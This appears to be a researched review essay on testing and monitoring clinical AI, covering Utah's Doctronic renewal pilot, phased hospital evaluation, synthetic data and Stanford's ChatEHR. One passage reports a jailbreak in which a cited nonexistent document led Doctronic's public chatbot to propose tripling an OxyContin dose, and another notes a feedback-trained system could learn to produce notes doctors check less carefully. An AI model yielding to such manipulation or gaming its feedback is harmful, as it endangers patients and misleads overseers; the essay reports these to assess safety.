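Published accounts differ on how many renewals doctors must check before the AI can act alone. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics both reported 250 in each drug category, and Fortune reported that doctors check 10% after that. According to the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, doctors review the output for the first 250 patients. The difference matters because a total of 250 would average little more than one renewal for each of the 192 drugs.

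Even 250 per category is a modest test. Suppose that doctors find no serious error in any of them. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1.2%

At that rate, 20,000 renewals would include about 240 serious errors. The true number could well be far lower, but 250 clean reviews would not be enough to show that. Checking a 10% sample afterwards would reveal errors slowly, because each error has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. About 22 serious errors would have to occur before there was a 90% chance that a doctor had seen at least one.

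### Evidence and independence

Celi, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and Hernandez-Boussard responded with a letter to the *BMJ*, "Evidence, transparency, and scope: concerns about Doctronic". She also co-wrote a *Nature Medicine* commentary with Gorijavolu and four others, "What Utah's clinical AI sandbox reveals about independent oversight". Stanford lists both among her 2026 publications. Other critics have argued with the company and the state about the same subjects.

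Doctronic's main evidence was a study it released in July 2025. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the AI reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases, and its treatment plan aligned with theirs in 99%. The results impressed state officials, but diagnosing an urgent-care patient is a different task from renewing a blood-pressure prescription, which mostly requires noticing the occasional patient who should stop taking the drug.

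As in the bowel-disease study, an AI that always gave the more common answer would score well. If doctors would refuse 2% of renewals, software that approved everything would agree with them 98% of the time and miss every dangerous case. The useful figure is the AI's sensitivity, or how often it flags renewals that a careful doctor would refuse or question. The state has invited its medical board to look at agreement rates and at how often the AI escalates cases, but neither measure alone gives that figure.

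Agreement between the AI and the doctor also cannot reveal an error they share. If both see the same incomplete history, both may approve a drug that the patient's full record would rule out. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. It weighed the advantages of access against the fact that American clinicians routinely renew prescriptions with limited information. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it leaves the shared errors undetected.

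The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months and two monthly reports from the company. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed and rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. This early update does not give the number of those cases. Doctronic supplied the data, made the first assessment of its own errors, and agreed with the Office to change what data it would collect. None of this implies bad faith, but the results would be more convincing if outside doctors chose the cases and graded them without knowing what the AI had decided.

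Doctors have had a limited role in overseeing the programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists oversee it, none of them a doctor. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants the pilot suspended, says the state did not consult its Medical Licensing Board before the launch. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for immediate suspension.

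The state refused the next day. Officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, that the state has no financial interest in any company, and that it can modify or cancel the pilot if the AI does not meet safety benchmarks. Their strongest point was that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answers the call for an immediate halt, but it is a weak defence of the later phases, when a doctor will no longer approve every renewal.

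Security is also in dispute. Outsiders cited a nonexistent document to get Doctronic's public chatbot to say it would triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid. Doctronic and the state replied that the pilot runs on a different, hardened system, The Next Web (2026) reported. The pilot also excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. An independent security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the Office judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

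### The argument from access

The best argument for the pilot is that patients are already harmed when they can't get refills. Someone who cannot get an appointment may go without blood-pressure tablets for weeks. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz gave the familiar example of a patient who reaches the pharmacy and finds no renewal available. The company also says the risk is low because a licensed clinician has already prescribed each drug and the patient has already taken it. Independent pharmacists and the state reviewed the list of drugs, which excludes narcotics, stimulants and injectables.

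Omaar (2026) makes a broader case for the sandbox in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, arguing that avoiding AI does not make it safe and that a sandbox can widen access to useful tools while limiting clinical risk. Eric Bressman criticises Utah's approach but does not oppose AI prescribing. He and other experts told the Inquirer that AI should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train and sit examinations for years before getting a licence.

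The access argument deserves weight. In a paper on rural health care, Hernandez-Boussard and her co-authors ask researchers to compare AI with the care people can actually get. By that standard, an AI that makes occasional mistakes could still help patients who would otherwise go untreated, but it would leave those who could easily have seen their own doctor worse off.

But so far the state has little evidence that access has improved. Its Office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It did have anecdotes about round-the-clock availability, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. Phase 1 cannot test the main promise, because every renewal still uses a doctor's time.

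### From renewals to new prescriptions

Critics also worry about what the pilot could lead to. In January Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases. Gerke and colleagues warn in a paper described by Illinois News Bureau that renewals could lead to AI issuing first prescriptions on its own. Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the problem of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after adoption without the same scrutiny it first received. According to TechTarget, she also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient.

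In July, Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Utah's register still listed it in Phase 1 on 5 October, nine months into a 12-month agreement, according to iatroX's *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)* (2026). Doctors approve renewals first in that phase, so the pilot had produced no evidence about how the AI performs without that approval.

iatroX also mentions a Utah pilot by a second company, Nolla Health, which went straight to initial prescriptions, for acne. As with Doctronic, doctors' review of prescriptions loosens in stages.

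Acne is a fairly cautious choice of condition because it is seldom dangerous. But Doctronic's argument that a clinician has already made the original decision does not apply to a first prescription, where the AI must judge whether the patient needs the drug at all. A wrong judgement could do more harm with the antibiotics that Doctronic's founders have in mind, since a patient with a different illness might wait longer for the right treatment.

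## How should a health system test a tool before and after it enters use?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets stages of review for one company's product. Most AI tools in American hospitals have no such agreement, so hospitals must decide for themselves how to test them. In February 2025, You, Hernandez-Boussard and three colleagues proposed in *npj Digital Medicine* that hospitals copy the four phases of a drug trial. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) had already proposed phases of research for medical AI, modeled on drug and device trials, in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. The 2025 framework is for health systems that want to move a tool they built or bought from a pilot into everyday use. It also covers tools that do not count as medical devices, which US regulators may never examine.

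### Four phases borrowed from drug trials

*Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes the phases with examples of each. Phase 1 tests safety without affecting anyone's care. The team runs the tool on old records, or in "silent mode", where it processes current patients' data but clinicians never see the output. The team also compares the hospital's patients with those in the training data and looks for bias between groups. For example, an LLM might read past notes and judge which patients qualified for a clinical trial, so a wrong rejection would not keep anyone out of the trial.

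Phase 2 tests efficacy, meaning performance under ideal conditions. The tool now receives live data, but few or no staff see its output. The team checks that the right data reach the model, decides which nurse, doctor or pharmacist will act on each output, and sets thresholds for later monitoring. In Anbil and Khot's example, software predicts admissions from the emergency department, but its predictions are hidden from staff while the team improves their accuracy.

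Phase 3 tests effectiveness by having staff in several clinical settings use the tool and comparing the results with the current standard of care. Stanford and Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, piloted ambient documentation this way. The software listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to edit. Evaluators compare the notes with ones that clinicians wrote themselves, and also measure burnout.

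In phase 4, the team monitors the tool's performance, safety and fairness for everyone who uses it or receives care with its help. The team recalibrates the tool when any of these declines and withdraws it if it doesn't work. The reasons doctors type when they override an alert may reveal a fault.

The rules for moving from one phase to the next are the least developed part. Anbil and Khot's account has no numerical pass marks, so hospitals must set their own. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since an error rate tolerable in a draft email would be unacceptable in a drug dose. But a team that has spent a year on a tool will be tempted to call a mediocre result good enough. Sponsors of drug trials normally have to name their main outcome before they see any results, and hospitals could do the same with little extra work.

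The analogy with drugs is weakest at phase 2. Patients in a phase 2 drug trial take the drug, but clinicians in a hidden test don't see the model's predictions, so the predictions can't help patients and the test shows only whether the model is accurate on live data. The first evidence about the tool's effect on patients comes in phase 3, and its strength depends on how the hospital chooses who gets the tool. If the most enthusiastic doctors volunteer for ambient documentation, their burnout might have improved without it. Assigning clinics at random would avoid this problem.

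### Synthetic patients

Phase 1 includes comparing the hospital's patients with those in the training data, which is harder when some of the training records are synthetic. Synthetic records are artificial ones that imitate the statistical patterns of real records. Developers sometimes add them when they lack real cases because of privacy rules or because a condition is rare. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* that this can produce "synthetic trust", which they define as unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data. It arises when people assume that the data preserve the clinical patterns and diversity of real populations.

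In their clearest example, a developer generates 1,000 synthetic records from ten Native American patients. The records contain no information about anyone beyond those ten, even though the dataset now seems to represent the group well. They can also threaten the patients' privacy by reproducing a rare combination of traits that identifies one of them. If developers train new models on the output of old ones, rare cases gradually disappear from the data, a process known as model collapse.

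Koul and colleagues propose safeguards at three stages:

- When generating data, developers should document their method, the ratio of synthetic to real cases, and known gaps, such as a missing stage of kidney disease. Clinicians should look for implausible records.
- When building the model, developers should test for fragility. They should measure how far performance drops on real data and how much of the variety in real records the synthetic ones retain, with 80% as a suggested minimum.
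- At deployment, developers should disclose the synthetic origins of the data and the risk of re-identification, keep comparing accuracy with real-world results, and flag predictions that rely mostly on synthetic features.

Koul and colleagues also suggest rough limits: a divergence of at most 10% from real data, a fall in sensitivity of at most 5% in under-represented groups, and a re-identification risk of at most 1%. They offer these as examples, without experiments to support them. The sensitivity limit would be impossible to check when a developer has few real patients with a disease to test on, which is the case that worries them. With ten patients, one extra missed diagnosis lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points. Only more real patients would solve that, and Koul and colleagues recommend recruiting them.

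The limits also show whether trust in a model would be justified, but not how much people trust it, so researchers would have to study doctors to learn whether they overtrust it.

The proposals concern tabular records, such as laboratory values and diagnosis codes, and exclude synthetic text and images. They apply more directly to risk-prediction models than to LLMs.

### Why the benefits go unmeasured

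In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, Angus, Khera and colleagues explain why few tools get the equivalent of phase 3. The report came out in October 2025, after a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. Its 51 authors include Hernandez-Boussard and employees of Google, Microsoft and Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records.

Often nobody has to measure a tool's effects. US law exempts much administrative, wellness and decision-support software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and even FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof of better outcomes. It is also unclear who should measure the effects. A company that sells billing software may measure revenue, and the hospital that buys it may lack the money or expertise to measure anything else. Angus and colleagues give the example of operating-room scheduling software, which could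 change how quickly patients get urgent surgery, though the hospital might never connect the change with the software.

Measuring a tool's effect is also hard and expensive, and an evaluation can cost more than developing the tool did. The effect depends on the tool's interface, its users' training and the setting. Studies of rare events must be very large. For example, researchers enrolled more than 400,000 people to find out whether a smartwatch could identify atrial fibrillation.

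Hospitals have standards for using AI responsibly, but most concern safety, such as detecting hallucinations, or compliance with procedures. A hallucination check can show that every sentence in a summary is true, but not whether the summary changed how the doctor treated the patient. Angus and colleagues say that no monitoring standard proposed so far addresses how to determine effectiveness across settings and over time.

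They set four priorities:

1. Patients, clinicians, developers, regulators and health systems should work together throughout a tool's life, because nobody can fully evaluate its effects until it is in use.
2. Researchers should develop faster ways to measure effects on health. One design they recommend is the stepped-wedge trial, in which departments receive the tool at different times in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.
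3. Health systems need a shared data infrastructure that represents the whole country. Records could stay at each hospital while researchers analyse them jointly.
4. Governments and markets should create incentives to take part. The model is a federal programme that spent $35 billion on electronic health records, which more than 97% of health systems adopted within a decade.

Angus and colleagues make a more convincing case for the problem than for their remedy. They acknowledge that comprehensive evaluation with current methods would probably be prohibitively expensive, so their plan depends on methods that do not exist yet. The precedent is also imperfect, because it is much harder to judge whether a hospital has evaluated an AI tool well than to see whether it has installed a record system.

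### What Stanford monitors

Stanford's ChatEHR, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart, shows how much a well-resourced hospital can already do. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford built and monitors it. The study is not Hernandez-Boussard's, but its last author, Michael Pfeffer, co-wrote the four-phase framework with her.

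ChatEHR has a chat window and seven "automations", which apply fixed instructions to many records. One screens records for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Stanford tried two automations in small pilots first. Two-thirds of the summaries in an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one in eight of the end-of-shift drafts for nurses.

The team monitors whether the software runs without errors (system integrity), whether its output is accurate (performance), and whether it produces the intended benefit (impact). Whenever the underlying model changes, the team reruns each automation on records for which clinicians have already agreed on the right answers. For the hospice automation, 81% of clinicians' feedback was positive, and doctors referred 20% of the patients whom users had confirmed as suitable. The referral rate is a useful sign that people act on the output,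 but doctors would have referred some of those patients anyway.

The chat window is harder to monitor because clinicians can ask it anything. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users ran 23,000 sessions. Their requests fell into 849 clusters of medical tasks, and only 10 of the 20 most common matched a task in MedHELM.

Summaries were the most frequent request. The team had another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare 719 of them with the patients' records. On average, each summary contained 0.73 hallucinations, which had no support in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. Gemini was given only the passages that a search had retrieved, so it may have counted a true statement as a hallucination when the search missed its source. The averages do not separate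 trivial errors from dangerous ones.

The combined error rate was 2.33 errors per summary, only slightly lower than the 2.49 in the pilot. Stanford's executives saw the pilot findings before they approved the wider launch, but Shah and colleagues do not give an error rate that would have stopped it, a gap the four-phase framework shares.

Shah and colleagues estimate first-year savings of $6 million, using a method that counts lower costs, staff time and new revenue. For the chat window, the calculation is:

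100 daily users × 3 queries × 10 minutes = 50 hours a day

50 hours × $120 × 365 days ≈ $2.2 million a year

The ten minutes saved per query is an assumption. If each query saved two minutes, the value would be about $440,000. Shah and colleagues also concede that the time saved often comes in periods too short for other work.

Stanford has done much of what phases 1, 2 and 4 require. Shah and colleagues do not report the main test of phase 3, a comparison of patients' outcomes with and without ChatEHR. They do describe one case in which pathologists could not fully diagnose a lymph-node biopsy after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR then found a diagnosis from another institution that led to the answer. A trial could show how often ChatEHR helps in this way, and how often a false statement in a summary misleads a doctor.

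### Software that keeps changing

A drug's formula normally stays the same throughout a trial, but an LLM tool may change every few months. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, criticise what they call linear deployment, in which developers train a model, freeze it, put it into use and then monitor it. They argue that LLMs can keep learning from new data and users after launch. A tool's results also depend on its users and interface, which change even when the model does not. Hospitals may soon run so many interacting models that testing each one alone becomes impractical.

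They propose "dynamic deployment", in which training, use and evaluation continue at once. The hospital tests the whole system, including the people who use it. It tracks outcomes such as readmissions within 30 days or the time doctors spend on each note, then responds by retraining the model, changing its instructions or training the staff. Adaptive drug trials are a precedent, since researchers use early results to decide how to assign later patients to treatments.

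The objection is right that evidence can go out of date. A benefit found in phase 3 may no longer hold if the vendor replaces the model a month later. Phase 4 of the framework provides for updates, but hospitals also need to know when an updated tool should return to an earlier phase. A reasonable rule would be to repeat the phase 1 tests after every change and the phase 3 comparison after a major one. Hernandez-Boussard may well accept the general point, because she co-wrote a *JAMA* report conceding that a linear sequence does not easily fit AI.

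Dynamic deployment has its own problems. A system that learns from feedback gets better at whatever the feedback rewards. If a hospital rewards shorter time per note, the system may learn to write notes that doctors check less carefully. Constant change also makes it harder to tell which version harmed a patient.

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals cannot alter the internal parameters of many leading models, because vendors don't allow it. They also say that the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits in surgical robots and fully autonomous systems, which would include the later phases of Utah's pilot. For most hospitals, the immediate problem is probably vendor updates rather than models that keep learning during use, and hospitals can handle updates by repeating the four phases.

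### What should phase 4 look for?

In phase 4, hospitals check for drift, a decline in accuracy as circumstances change. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that the usual checks suit narrow predictive models but not LLMs. A model that learned to predict sepsis from one hospital's patients will get worse as the patients change. An LLM did not learn a specific clinical task from a defined group of patients, so hospitals cannot assume it will decline in the same way. Its performance may change for other reasons, such as a new prompt, outdated medical knowledge or a different workflow.

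Kellogg and colleagues propose organising monitoring by capability, such as summarising or translating, instead of by task. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses an LLM for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely to raise an alarm. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the model loses information once the input exceeds a certain length, and one fix improves all three tools.

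Pooling results across tasks makes it easier to tell a real rise in omissions from chance. Suppose staff check 200 documents a month for each of three tasks and usually find omissions in 2% of them, or four per task. If the rate doubles in all three, they will find about eight per task. Chance alone would produce eight or more in any one task about one month in 20. The total across the three tasks would rise from 12 to about 24, which chance alone would produce less than once in 500 months.

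Pooling can also hide a fault. If only the patient instructions get worse, the total rises from 12 to about 16, and chance alone would produce a count that high in about one month in six. Hospitals should look at both the pooled and the separate figures. Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses will still need task-specific monitoring.

Under this proposal, several groups would share the work of monitoring. A hospital's AI developers would build dashboards and set error thresholds. A second LLM would screen outputs cheaply and often, and people would review the ones it flagged. Senior managers would run the monitoring centrally and make someone responsible for finding the cause of any decline in performance. The managers would also have to find out about prompts that staff write for their own use and never report. Hospitals that use the same model could share what they find.

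People should also review a random sample of the outputs the second LLM does not flag, in case both models make the same mistakes.

Kellogg and colleagues offer a proposal and leave the error thresholds for later work. Stanford's experience gives the proposal some support, since the ChatEHR team already checks summaries from many departments as one group. The objection changes what hospitals should look for in phase 4, but they still need the phase.

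### Who can afford to test?

The LLMs behind ChatEHR's chat window cost about $1,500 a month, or $0.16 per query. These figures exclude the staff who build and monitor the system, who are probably a much larger expense and harder for a small hospital to afford than the LLMs.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. Testing is less common. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites research in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models and 44% assessed bias, with higher rates mainly among larger and more profitable hospitals. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons hospitals skip thorough tests, including cost,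 a lack of technical capacity and a belief that nobody requires them.

Rural hospitals have the least capacity to adopt AI, according to a 2026 paper in *NEJM AI* by Hwang, Rice and Hernandez-Boussard. *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains*, a study of 6,173 US hospitals, found that a rural location was associated with lower predicted adoption of clinical AI.

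Their principle of comparing AI with the care now available, not with an ideal, matters most in phase 3, because the standard of care differs from place to place. For example, a tool might detect 85% of strokes on brain scans. Using it in place of a city hospital specialist who detects 95% would mean missing ten more strokes in every 100, but using it in place of a rural hospital's overnight generalist who detects 70% would mean catching 15 more.

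But comparing a tool only with poor care sets a low standard. The rural hospital could perhaps spend the same money on a video link to a specialist, so a fair test should include that option. Angus and colleagues also warn against deploying risky tools in places poorly equipped to detect harm. Rural hospitals may have the most to gain from AI, but they are the least able to run phases 3 and 4 on their own.

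Small hospitals also see too few cases to test a tool quickly on their own. A hospital that sees two strokes a month would need more than four years to collect 100 cases, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times. Fifty such hospitals together would see 100 cases in a month. They would need funding for a shared data system, which the federal Rural Health Transformation Program might pay for.
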